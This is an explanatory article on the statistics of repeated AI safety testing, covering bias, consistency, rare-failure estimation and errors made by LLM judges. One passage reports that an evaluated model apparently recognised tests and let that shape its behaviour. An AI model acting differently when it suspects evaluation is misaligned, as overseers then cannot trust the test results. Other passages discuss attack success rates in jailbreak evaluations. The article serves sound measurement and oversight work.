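# Turning repeated runs of AI safety tests into risk estimates: bias, squared error and discrete scores

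## What is being estimated when a safety test is repeated

Companies that build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, test them for unsafe behaviour. Evaluators typically give the model a set of prompts and check each response. Some prompts openly ask for something harmful, such as instructions for self-harm, while others look innocent but still carry a risk, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. According to Anthropic's guidance, *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a safety test measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, and how severe that harm would be. Anthropic uses the results to decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to ship with it and what the next round of safety training should address.

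An LLM can answer the same prompt differently each time. It may refuse a dangerous request nine times and comply on the tenth, so evaluators learn little from one response. They repeat the test, average the scores and often treat the average as the model's risk. That last step needs an argument, because "risk" can mean several quantities, and an average close to one may be far from another.

### Why the same prompt gives different scores

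An LLM writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. An early draw can determine whether the model refuses, because a response that opens with "I can't" will usually go on to refuse and one that opens with "Sure" usually won't. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so in principle repeated runs should give the same response.

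In practice, outputs still vary at temperature zero, for example because of batching, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The provider's computers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change how the arithmetic rounds. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response follows from that token.

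In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) ran 90 safety prompts on four models at temperature zero, first three times each and then 100 times each. For every model, fewer prompts got through 100 runs without a failure than got through three, though the comparison is a little rough because the short round used a three-level score and the long round used a set of labels. In a separate calibration round, also at temperature zero, one small model, Gemma 3N E4B, failed in about 5.5% of runs, which Broadwater reads as a sign of non-deterministic behaviour. The failure rate alone can't show that, because a model that failed every time on 5.5% of the prompts and never on the rest would have the same rate.

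Test results for agents, which are models that use tools and run programs over many steps, also depend on the computing environment. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares one Claude model's results on the same programming tasks under six settings for computing resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap on resources than under the strictest limits. Anthropic's engineers also saw pass rates change with the time of day, probably because the model's response times vary with traffic, though they did not measure that effect. These tests measured capability, but safety tests of agents need the same kind of environment, and an agent that runs out of memory halfway never reaches an unsafe step it might have taken later.

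The same response can receive different scores if it is scored twice, because large tests often use another LLM as the scorer, and that LLM samples tokens too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check such a scorer against human judgements on a representative sample, and to consider whether a fixed rule could replace it.

### Runs, scores and the sample mean

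A *run*, also called a trial, attempt or epoch, is one execution of the model on one prompt or task, ending in one *score*. The *judge*, which can be a model, a program or a person, assigns the score. In the simplest case the score is 1 if the model behaved unsafely and 0 if it did not. The *failure probability* of a prompt, written *p*, is the chance that a single run on that prompt produces the unsafe behaviour.

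This probability is specific to one combination of prompt, model and conditions, so a different temperature or safeguard gives a different *p*. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) compares safety evaluations with laboratory experiments. A drug that slows growth in two lines of cancer cells may not slow it in a third, and a model's result under one set of conditions likewise needs further evidence before anyone extends it to another.

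It also depends on what counts as a failure, and here the stakes are larger than one might expect. Broadwater compared Gemma 3N E4B with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, under three definitions:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful responses and other non-refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
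| The above and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

All three rows come from the same 9,000 responses per model. Depending on the row, Gemma looks two and a half to eleven times as failure-prone as the other model, and repeating the test more times would not settle which ratio is right.

Three more terms come from statistics. The *estimand* is the quantity one wants to know, fixed before any data are collected. An *estimator* is a rule that turns the observed scores into a number meant to approximate the estimand, and the number it yields on a given occasion is the *estimate*. The estimator that most evaluators use is the *sample mean*: add up all the scores and divide by the number of runs. With *m* prompts, *n* runs on each, and X_ij standing for the score of run *j* on prompt *i*, it is

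sample mean = (sum of all X_ij) / (m × n).

Suppose a test has 100 prompts, each run 10 times. The model's failure probability is p = 0.001 on 98 of the prompts and p = 0.5 on the other two. The average failure probability is (98 × 0.001 + 2 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.01098, or about 1.1%. Across the 1,000 runs, we would expect about 11 failures, ten of them from the two prompts with p = 0.5.

The evaluator sees only failure counts, not these probabilities. There might be six failures on one prompt, four on another, one on a third and none on the remaining 97, for a total of 11 and a sample mean of 1.1%. The evaluator can't tell whether the third prompt has p = 0.1, or has p = 0.001 and happened to fail once. Ten clean runs don't establish that a prompt is safe either, since a prompt with p = 0.05 would produce no failures in ten runs about 60% of the time.

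A second model, which we will call the even model, has p = 0.011 on each of the 100 prompts and would have practically the same average. Real test results differ in this way too. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of LLMs scored roughly 83% on average. On one task, answering questions about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on any given question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the other, judging logical arguments, performance varied less between questions, but the models were less consistent on each one.

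### Five estimands that go by the name of risk

The most immediate estimand is the average failure probability over exactly the prompts the evaluators tested, called the *fixed-benchmark target*. In the running example, it is 1.1%. It is the right quantity for comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts, for example to check whether a round of safety training reduced failures on them.

But users will type prompts that nobody tested, so someone deciding on a release usually wants the *population target*, which is the average failure probability over the wider set of prompts from which the tested ones were drawn. NIST makes the same distinction for capability tests, calling the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, and observes that evaluators often report a grand mean without saying which one they are estimating. The sample mean is the same for both targets, but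 its uncertainty differs.

The two can differ widely. Suppose the 100 prompts are a random draw from a large collection. If 1% of that collection consists of bad prompts with p = 0.5, and the rest have p = 0.001, the population target is about 0.6%. If 4% are bad, it is about 2.1%. A draw of 100 prompts would contain exactly two bad ones about 18% of the time in the first case and 15% of the time in the second, so the running example is consistent with both. Many safety prompts are not drawn at random, however. When experts write them by hand to provoke failures, it is unclear what wider set they represent, and the population target has no definite value until someone defines that set.

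When people can try again, the estimand that matters is the *at-least-one-failure probability*, the chance that *k* runs on a prompt contain one or more failures. If the runs are independent, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. With k = 10, it is about 1% for a safe prompt in the running example and 99.9% for a bad one, and the average over the 100 prompts is 3.0%. For the even model, it is 10.5% on every prompt. An attacker needs only one success, so this is the quantity to use when deciding how many retries to allow or how soon to suspend an account that keeps sending the same dangerous request.

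By that measure the even model is more than three times as risky as the one in the running example. The order reverses for the failure probability of the *worst prompt*, which is 50% in the running example and 1.1% for the even model, so which model is safer depends on the estimand. The worst-prompt probability should matter far more than any average to a developer deciding whether a safeguard will hold against people who search for weak spots and share what they find. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly suggests mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment.

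The last of the five is *expected harm*, which depends on how often failures happen in use and how much damage each one does. Broadwater estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of queries by the failure probability. At 1.1%, 100,000 queries would produce about 1,100 failures. Broadwater offers this as a first approximation for independent runs under fixed conditions. It also assumes that users send the tested prompts in the same proportions as the test did, which may not be true. If hardly anyone types the two bad prompts, the true number is much smaller. Accounting for severity means weighting each failure by the harm it does. One needs expected harm to decide whether the benefits of a release outweigh its dangers, or whether a costly safeguard is worth having.

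### How developers run and report these tests

Anthropic says that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built. Taken literally, that is a claim about the fixed-benchmark target. But the decisions Anthropic wants to base on such results also require other estimands. Readiness to deploy depends on how the model handles new prompts and on expected harm. The choice of safeguards depends largely on repeated attempts and on the worst prompts.

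Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written to accompany a $5 million grant program, recommends that outside researchers run each evaluation several times and average the scores to reduce variation between runs. It also suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex tests that involve long conversations, and at least 1,000 for simpler, single-exchange tests. Extra runs give more precise estimates of the failure probabilities for prompts already in the test, but only extra prompts can reveal a weakness that the existing set misses. Anthropic also asks for cases of differing severity so that researchers can break the results down by level, which keeps a rare grave failure from being obscured by many minor ones.

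Developers sometimes report an *exceedance rate*, the share of runs whose score reaches or passes a stated threshold, instead of a plain average of the scores. For its model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had a judge rate transcripts from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape what it did. Anthropic then reported that 43% of the transcripts were rated 6 or higher (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). An exceedance rate is still a sample mean, but each score is first converted to one if it meets the threshold and to zero if it does not.

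Other ways of combining runs change the quantity being estimated. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators measure different things depending on whether they take the mean of the runs on each item, a majority vote, or pass@k, the capability-testing name for the at-least-one probability. Its guide deals mainly with capability and leaves out propensity tests, but the warning applies even more strongly to safety. For example, if a model fails on a prompt 30% of the time, a majority vote over five runs would record that prompt as safe in about 84% of evaluations.

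The sample mean is the usual starting point, whatever the decision. For which of the five estimands is it a good estimator? And should "good" mean that it is right on average over many repetitions of the evaluation, or that it is seldom far from the truth?

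## Unbiasedness: what it guarantees and what it does not

Statisticians call an estimator *unbiased* if it is right on average over many repetitions. The repetitions are imaginary. Picture an evaluator who carries out the whole evaluation again and again, with the same prompts and the same number of runs but fresh randomness, and writes down the estimate each time. The *bias* is the average of those estimates minus the true value. If T is the estimator and g is the estimand,

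bias(T) = E[T] − g,

where E, the expected value, is the average over every data set that could have come up, with each one counting in proportion to its probability.

*Unbiased estimator*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, defines an estimator as unbiased only if its bias is zero whatever the true value is. This condition rules out an evaluator who runs no tests and always reports a failure rate of 1%. That estimate has zero bias for a model that fails exactly 1% of the time, but it is wrong for every other model.

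### Why the sample mean is unbiased

Take m prompts with n runs on each, and let p_i be the failure probability of prompt i. The score X_ij is 1 with probability p_i and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is p_i. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, which gives

E[sample mean] = (n × p_1 + … + n × p_m) / (m × n) = (p_1 + … + p_m) / m.

The right-hand side is the fixed-benchmark target. In the running example, with two bad prompts among 100, the sample mean might be 0.9% in one evaluation and 1.3% in the next, but its long-run average is 1.098%. If the prompts are drawn at random from a wider set, the expected value of each p_i is the average over that set, so the sample mean is also unbiased for the population target.

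The proof does not require the scores to be identically distributed, so it holds in the running example, where the prompts' failure probabilities differ by a factor of 500. More surprisingly, it does not require the scores to be independent either. Suppose a caching fault makes the software return the first response to each prompt ten times. The ten scores on a bad prompt are then all ones or all zeros, and ten runs provide no more information than one. The sample mean will usually be near 0%, 1% or 2%, but its expected value is still 1.098%.

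Dependence between responses can even be useful. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have a model write many responses in parallel, pausing at set points. At each pause, software groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in a rare failure, then copies responses in the promising groups and drops some of the others. Each response has a weight, and this step leaves each group's total weight unchanged, so a response from a heavily copied group counts for less. The estimate is the total weight of the responses that end in failure. Many of these responses share an opening, so they are far from independent, yet Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is exactly unbiased for any number of responses and any way of grouping them, although a poor grouping makes it less precise.

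The proof does need a fixed design and correct scores. Suppose the evaluator suspects the two bad prompts and runs them 50 times each instead of 10. We would then expect about 51 failures in 1,080 runs, so the sample mean would average 4.7%. If the evaluator had planned those extra runs in advance, averaging within each prompt first and then across prompts would remove the bias. If the decision to add runs depends on the scores, even that method can be biased. If a judge misses a tenth of all failures, every p_i in the proof becomes 0.9 × p_i, and the sample mean is then an unbiased estimate of 0.9 times the true failure rate.

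When all runs have the same expected value, any weighted average of the scores is unbiased as long as the weights add up to one, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics shows. The first score alone is therefore unbiased, and unbiasedness gives no reason to prefer the average of all 1,000 runs. The reason to use every run is to reduce variance. Halmos (1946), in *The Theory of Unbiased Estimation*, proved that when runs are independent and share one distribution, the unbiased estimator that treats them all alike has the smallest variance.

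### Right on average, wrong every time

Suppose now that a model fails on a prompt with probability p = 1/10,000, or 0.01%, and the evaluator makes 1,000 independent runs.

| Failures in 1,000 runs | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| 2 or more | 0.5% | 0.2% or more |

The average of these estimates is exactly 0.01%, as the proof shows, but no single evaluation can return that value. About nine times in ten the evaluator reports zero risk, and otherwise reports a risk at least ten times too high.

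Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that when p is far below 1/n, the sample mean is almost always zero and so can't distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20. This helps explain a common observation, reported in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), that failure estimates start near zero and settle only after a moderate number of samples. That paper concludes that shallow evaluation substantially underestimates risk. A typical short test does underestimate it, but the sample mean has the same expected value after 10 runs as after 10,000, so this is not bias in the formal sense. Short tests of rare failures usually give an estimate of zero and occasionally give one that is far too high, so someone who looks at one series of runs will probably see zero.

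The plain mean over 1,000 runs is unbiased but nearly useless when p is 0.01%, and other unbiased estimators do much better. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the alteration by weighting each harmful response by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. If the alteration made every harmful response 1,000 times likelier, p would rise from 0.01% to 10%, and 500 samples would contain about 50 harmful responses. Each would have a weight of 0.001, so the estimate would be 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.01%. In practice the ratios vary from response to response, but Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples can be enough for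 probabilities around 0.01%. They note that because the method is unbiased, its error depends entirely on its variance.

### Unbiased in the mean and unbiased in the median

Under another definition of having no systematic error, an estimator is *median-unbiased* if it is as likely to overestimate the true value as to underestimate it. *Median-Unbiased Estimators* (Birnbaum, 1964) compares the two definitions and tabulates how far common estimators depart from the second. When the expected number of failures is 0.1, as in the example above, its table implies that the ordinary mean underestimates about 90% of the time. With p = 1% and the same 1,000 runs, the mean would underestimate about 46% of the time and overestimate about 42%, so the two definitions nearly agree once failures are reasonably common.

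In AI evaluation, "unbiased" has been used in both senses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that one of their forecasting methods underestimated the true risk 34% of the time and another 72%. They called both biased because "an unbiased method should underestimate 50% of the time", which is the median criterion. The sample mean in our example is badly biased by that standard, even though it is unbiased in the usual sense. Readers of safety reports therefore need to check which sense is meant. From here on, "unbiased" on its own refers to the average.

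*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares its estimates with reference values on 41 targets. It reports a median ratio close to one, with 37 estimates within a factor of three. This median is taken across different targets, so it does not establish mean- or median-unbiasedness, which concern repeated estimates of a single target. A method that always overestimated half the targets and always underestimated the other half could still have a median ratio close to one.

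The median criterion does not help the evaluator with 1,000 clean runs. The rule must assign some estimate to a result of zero failures, and for any very small p that result comes up more than half the time. Unless the estimate equals p, the rule therefore errs in the same direction more than half the time, which violates the criterion. Birnbaum notes that no estimator can meet the criterion exactly with discrete data unless it adds random noise to the answer, which many statisticians dislike. His closest estimator without noise still reports zero after zero failures.

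Median-unbiasedness does have one advantage, which is that it still holds after the same order-preserving transformation is applied to the parameter and its estimate. If an estimate of p is too high half the time, then its logarithm is too high half the time as an estimate of log p. *On Small-Sample Estimation* (Brown, 1947) had already compared definitions of "unbiased" by how they behave when both the parameter and its estimate are transformed.

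Ordinary unbiasedness carries over only to linear transformations of an estimate, such as multiplying it by a fixed loss per failure. Suppose an attack works only if the model fails in two separate runs, so that its chance of success is p², or 1% when p = 0.1. An evaluator who makes ten runs and squares the observed failure rate will get 1.9% on average, because after squaring, an overestimate of p lands further above p² than an equally large underestimate lands below it. In this case an unbiased estimator of p² exists, namely S(S − 1) / (n(n − 1)), where S is the number of failures in n runs.

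### Quantities with no unbiased estimator

For many quantities no correction exists, and the proof is short. Suppose the evaluator makes n independent runs on one prompt with failure probability p. The data are a string of n zeros and ones, and a string with s ones has probability p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s). Whatever the estimator T is, its expected value is

E[T] = sum over all 2^n strings of T(string) × p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s).

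The values T(string) are fixed numbers, because the evaluator has to choose the rule without knowing p. Multiply out the brackets and each term is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, and so is the sum. An unbiased estimator can therefore exist only for a quantity that is itself such a polynomial. The converse also holds. For each k up to n,

S(S − 1)…(S − k + 1) / (n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1))

is an unbiased estimator of p^k, and one can add these up to match any polynomial of degree n or less. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics credits the full result to the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who published it in 1950.

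The theorem rules out unbiased estimators for several quantities that evaluators care about. The odds of failure, p/(1 − p), grow without limit as p approaches 1. As p approaches 0, the expected number of runs until the first failure, 1/p, grows without limit, and log p, which is useful for comparing risks of very different sizes, falls without limit. A polynomial in p stays bounded for p between 0 and 1, so it can't equal any of these. But the probability of at least one failure in k runs is a polynomial of degree k, so it has an unbiased estimator as long as k is no larger than n.

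Release rules often depend on whether p is above 1%, which is perhaps the most awkward case for unbiasedness. If the right answer is scored as 1 for yes and 0 for no, an unbiased estimator would have to average exactly 0 for every p up to 1% and exactly 1 for every p above it. No estimator can do this with a fixed number of runs, because its average is a polynomial in p, and a polynomial that is zero along a whole interval is zero everywhere. The obvious rule is to answer yes when the observed rate exceeds 1%. With 1,000 runs and a true p of 0.9%, this rule gives a false yes about 29% of the time. More runs reduce that error but cannot remove the bias for every p.

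Similar reasoning shows that no estimator of the worst prompt's failure probability is unbiased. The expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in p_1, …, p_m, but the maximum of those numbers is not, because it has a kink wherever two prompts tie for worst. In the even model, p = 0.011 on each of 100 prompts. Ten runs on each will almost certainly produce at least one failure, and the prompt where it happens will have an observed rate of at least 10%. The highest observed rate is therefore almost always at least nine times the true worst-prompt probability.

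SFU's *STAT 801* lecture notes prove that the observed rate is the only unbiased estimator of p based on the failure count. If there were another, the difference between the two would have an expected value of zero for every p. That expected value is a polynomial in p, so all its coefficients must be zero, and comparing them one power at a time shows that the difference is zero for every count. A developer who reports a rate above zero after a test with no failures is therefore using a biased estimator, even if the reason for doing so is sensible.

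All of this assumes that the evaluator fixes n in advance. Lengyel shows in *Note on the Unbiased Estimation of a Function of the Parameter* that 1/p has an unbiased estimator if the evaluator instead keeps running the test until a chosen number of failures has occurred. The estimator is the total number of runs divided by the number of failures. The evaluator then can't know beforehand how long the test will take.

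### An unbiased estimator that makes no sense

Even when an unbiased estimator exists, it may be absurd. The standard example uses the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that occur independently at a steady rate. If a deployed model causes an average of λ serious failures per week, the probability of no serious failures in the next two weeks is exp(−2λ). The developer wants to estimate this probability from one week's count, X.

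The chance of k failures in a week is exp(−λ) × λ^k / k!, so an unbiased estimator T must satisfy

sum over k of T(k) × exp(−λ) × λ^k / k! = exp(−2λ).

Multiplying both sides by exp(λ) turns the right-hand side into exp(−λ), whose power series is the sum of (−1)^k × λ^k / k!. The two series agree for every λ only if their coefficients match, so the only solution is T(k) = (−1)^k.

The estimated probability of two clean weeks is therefore 1 after an even number of failures and −1 after an odd number. A developer who counted ten serious failures would report that the next two weeks are certain to be clean, and one who counted eleven would report a probability of −100%. *An Illuminating Counterexample* (Hardy, 2002) presents a counterexample to the idea that unbiased estimators are better than biased ones, and this case makes that idea hard to defend.

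The obvious alternative is to substitute the observed count X for λ and report exp(−2X). This plug-in estimate is substantially biased. At λ = 1, the true value is 0.135 and the estimate averages 0.42. But the estimate always lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the number of failures rises. At λ = 1, it is within 0.14 of the true value about 63% of the time, while the unbiased estimator is always at least 0.86 away.

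The problem arises from using one week of data to estimate the probability of no failures over the next two weeks. With w weeks of data and S failures in total, the unbiased estimator is (1 − 2/w)^S, which behaves reasonably from the third week on. Extrapolating further makes the problem worse. The only unbiased estimator of the probability of three clean weeks from one week's count X is (−2)^X, which takes the values 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on. *Maximum likelihood estimators uniformly minimize distribution variance among distribution unbiased estimators* (2015) attributes this version to the statistician Erich Lehmann. Safety evaluators routinely extrapolate from small tests to large deployments, so the problem is more relevant to them than it looks.

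### Unbiased is not the same as consistent

An estimate is *consistent* if it approaches the truth as more data are collected. Unbiasedness neither implies consistency nor follows from it. The rule that keeps only the first run is unbiased, but it returns 0 or 1 however many runs follow. Conversely, adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary safe run to the data gives the estimate (S + 1)/(n + 2), which is biased but consistent. With p = 1/10,000 and 1,000 runs, it averages 0.11%, eleven times the truth. With ten million runs, it averages 0.01001%, and the bias hardly matters.

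In Liu and colleagues' analysis, unbiasedness holds for any number of responses, but their proof of consistency needs further assumptions and requires the number of responses to grow without limit.

In safety tests, the sample mean converges on the fixed-benchmark target as the number of runs on the same prompts grows, but it converges on the population target only as the number of randomly drawn prompts grows.

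### When to insist on it

The best argument for unbiasedness is that errors cancel when someone averages many estimates. Suppose a regulator collects 400 independent evaluations of 1,000 runs each, and p is 1/10,000 (0.01%) in all of them. About 360 will report zero. Yet the average of the 400 will usually lie between 0.008% and 0.012%, which is a good estimate even though almost all the individual ones are useless. If every evaluator had used the rule with the imaginary runs, the average would settle near 0.11%, and collecting 4,000 evaluations would not help, because averaging does not remove bias. The sample mean in the running example also benefits from this cancellation, since it pools 100 small tests, most of which record no failures.

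Birnbaum suspects that the criterion of unbiasedness came from the seventeenth century, when valuers of goods for sale wanted a method that would treat buyer and seller fairly in the long run, even if individual valuations were off. Medicine has a similar concern today. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022), a guide to clinical trials whose design changes as results come in, warns that uncorrected bias can waste limited resources, deny patients effective treatments or expose them to unnecessary risks.

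But a developer deciding whether to release one model gets only one estimate. In our example, the 90% chance of seeing zero is balanced by a 10% chance of seeing a number at least ten times too high, but only across many evaluations that nobody will carry out. That balance doesn't protect the people who use the model after an estimate of zero. The statistician L. J. Savage, quoted by Birnbaum, wrote that "a serious reason to prefer unbiased estimates seems never to have been proposed". That seems too strong, given the regulator with 400 evaluations, but his objection is reasonable for a single decision. Lévy's *Is unbiasing estimators always justified?* argues that in many cases a simple biased estimator gives results closer to the true value than an unbiased one.

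Unbiasedness also allows overestimates to offset underestimates of the same size, but the two are rarely equally serious in a safety decision. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods for estimating probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5 in small language models. The importance-sampling methods can be unbiased in principle, but they often found no triggering input and returned zero. Another method tended to overestimate, so it could score better than a less biased method when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily. Parulekar and Liu suggest that the method that overestimates may be a reasonable choice for auditing catastrophic risks, while the less biased one may be better where false alarms are a serious problem.

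## Bias from scoring errors, stopping rules and discarded runs

The proof that the sample mean is unbiased assumes that every score is correct, that the evaluator fixed the number of runs in advance, and that every run ends in a score. Real evaluations often break at least one of these assumptions. The resulting bias does not shrink with more runs, so the estimate converges to the wrong value.

### What a judge's errors do to the observed rate

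Suppose a judge either flags a run as a failure or passes it as safe. Its *sensitivity* is the chance that it flags a run that really failed, and its *false-positive rate* is the chance that it flags a safe one. A share p of the runs fail and the other 1 − p are safe, so the expected observed rate is

sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p).

Take p = 0.1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In 100,000 runs we would expect 100 failures, of which the judge flags 90, and 99,900 safe runs, of which it flags 999. The observed rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the truth, and only one flag in twelve marks a real failure. The same judge does much less damage when failures are common:

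| True failure probability | Expected observed rate | Observed rate / true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 101 |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 11 |
| 1% | 1.89% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 9.9% | 0.99 |
| 50% | 45.5% | 0.91 |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true failure rate p at which false flags and missed failures cancel, which is 9.1% for this judge. The judge overstates the risk below that rate and understates it above. False flags also make improvements harder to detect. If safety training halves p from 0.2% to 0.1%, the observed rate falls only from 1.18% to 1.09%.

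### Correcting the observed rate

The expected observed rate is a linear function of p, so an evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve for p:

corrected estimate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It is unbiased if the two error rates are exactly right.

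The corrected estimate can also be negative. In 1,000 runs of our example, we expect about 11 flags. If there are only eight, the estimate is (0.8% − 1%) / 89%, or −0.22%. Negative estimates occur about 35% of the time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same correction on scientific peer reviews, sets them to zero. This avoids impossible probabilities but brings back some bias. In our example, the estimate then averages about 0.2%, twice the true value.

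The correction also raises variance, because it divides the random error in the observed rate by Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. This multiplies the variance by 1/J², which is 1.26 for our judge (J = 0.89) but 11 for a judge with J = 0.3. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that epidemiologists have found cases where the corrected estimate has a larger average squared error than the raw one.

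The evaluator has to estimate the judge's sensitivity from real failures and its false-positive rate from safe responses, using responses that both people and the judge have labelled. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels narrow the 95% confidence interval to a width of 10 percentage points. With too few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that when one error rate was estimated from three labels, three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

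Rare failures need far more labels than that. In our example, even with unlimited runs, the evaluator would need about 50,000 labelled safe responses to reduce the standard error of the corrected estimate (the typical size of its random error) to 0.05 percentage points, which is still half of p. If people labelled 50,000 of the model's responses without a judge, the standard error would be about 0.014 points. People could do less work by reading only the responses the judge flags, about 1,089 in 100,000. If they make no mistakes, they remove the false positives but not the judge's missed failures, so the estimate averages 0.09% instead of 0.1%.

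### Error rates that change with the model and the attack

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them saves on expensive labels. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works on new data if the judge's errors depend only on the true label of a response. Fiedler tested what happens when the errors also depend on which model wrote the response. On a set of biology questions, one judge had J = 0.38 for answers from one model and only 0.09 for answers from another. In one comparison of the two models, reusing the error rates produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign. Fiedler found that a different correction, PPI++, worked better. It bases its estimate on human labels of the tested model's own responses and uses the judge only to make that estimate more precise, so it needs new labels for every model.

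Safety judges seem to have the same problem. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, had two widely used judges score the same 5,269,564 responses from ten kinds of attack on 25 models. The judges' estimates of the attack success rate differed by up to 25 percentage points for a given attack and up to 24 for a given model. The gap varied a lot between attacks and between models, so the choice of judge could change how they rank.

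Beyer and colleagues also re-examined a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. According to an automated judge, o1 responded safely about 88% of the time and Claude about 79%. If the two models were equally safe, a gap that large would arise by chance only about four times in 1,000. Human labels gave 92% for o1 and 90% for Claude, so the judge had underestimated Claude's safety by more than o1's. The remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

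Judges and test setup both added noise. In another of their experiments, one attack's success rate on the same model ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on reasonable choices about prompt formatting, token filtering and numerical precision.

False positives also accumulate when an attacker makes many attempts. With a false-positive rate of 1% and 100 attempts per prompt, the judge will flag at least one response for 63% of prompts even if the model never fails. Beyer and colleagues recommend allowing for this when assessing such attacks and checking flagged responses by hand.

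*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group, did that checking on a large scale. People labelled 6,642 responses that one judge had already flagged, and rated only about a fifth of them harmful. On a balanced selection of these responses, four other judges did little better than chance. The title is somewhat too strong, because responses that one judge has already got wrong are probably harder than average, and the result does not give any judge's error rates over a whole test. But accuracy again depended on which model wrote the responses. One judge correctly classified 45% of one model's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of another's.

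The wording of the judge's instructions can also change the measured harmful rate. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the judge model and the responses fixed and tried 12 wordings of the same instructions. The rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, but only from 3.2% to 5.2% for GPT-4.1. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which wording is most accurate. An evaluator who changes the wording should measure the judge's error rates again.

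### Asking the same judge several times

An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same response, so evaluators often query it several times and average the results. Averaging does not reduce the bias, because every verdict has the same expected value.

A majority vote can help, but only if the errors are independent. Suppose every safe response has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged each time the judge scores it. A majority of five verdicts will then be wrong for about one safe response in 100,000. If the judge instead wrongly flags the same 1% of safe responses every time, the false-positive rate stays at 1%.

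Real judges are closer to the second case, according to Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. They collected 52,500 verdicts from seven open models on whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, with ten verdicts per answer under each of three prompts. If ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer, among answers with the same true label, then N verdicts are worth

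N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.8, ten verdicts are worth 1.22, and no number of verdicts is worth more than 1/ρ, or 1.25. On the half-correct, half-incorrect part of the benchmark, ρ lay between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. The figures may differ for safety judging, which they did not test.

Zhang and Martinez also tried to estimate the judge's error rates without human labels, using a *latent-class model*. This model treats the true label as hidden and finds the failure rate and error rates that best explain how many positive verdicts each response received. The standard version assumes that verdicts are independent once the true label is known, so when a judge repeats the same mistake on a response, the model counts the agreement as evidence that the verdicts are correct. Its 95% intervals for the false-positive rate missed the value computed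 from human labels in all 42 settings, and it underestimated the judge's total error every time.

Their own version adds ρ as a parameter. On the half-correct part of the benchmark its 95% intervals contained the human-label value about 90% of the time. It has limits, though, that no amount of data removes, because different combinations of failure rate, error rates and correlation can produce exactly the same pattern of verdicts:

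- If ρ is known, three verdicts per response are enough to tell the combinations apart.
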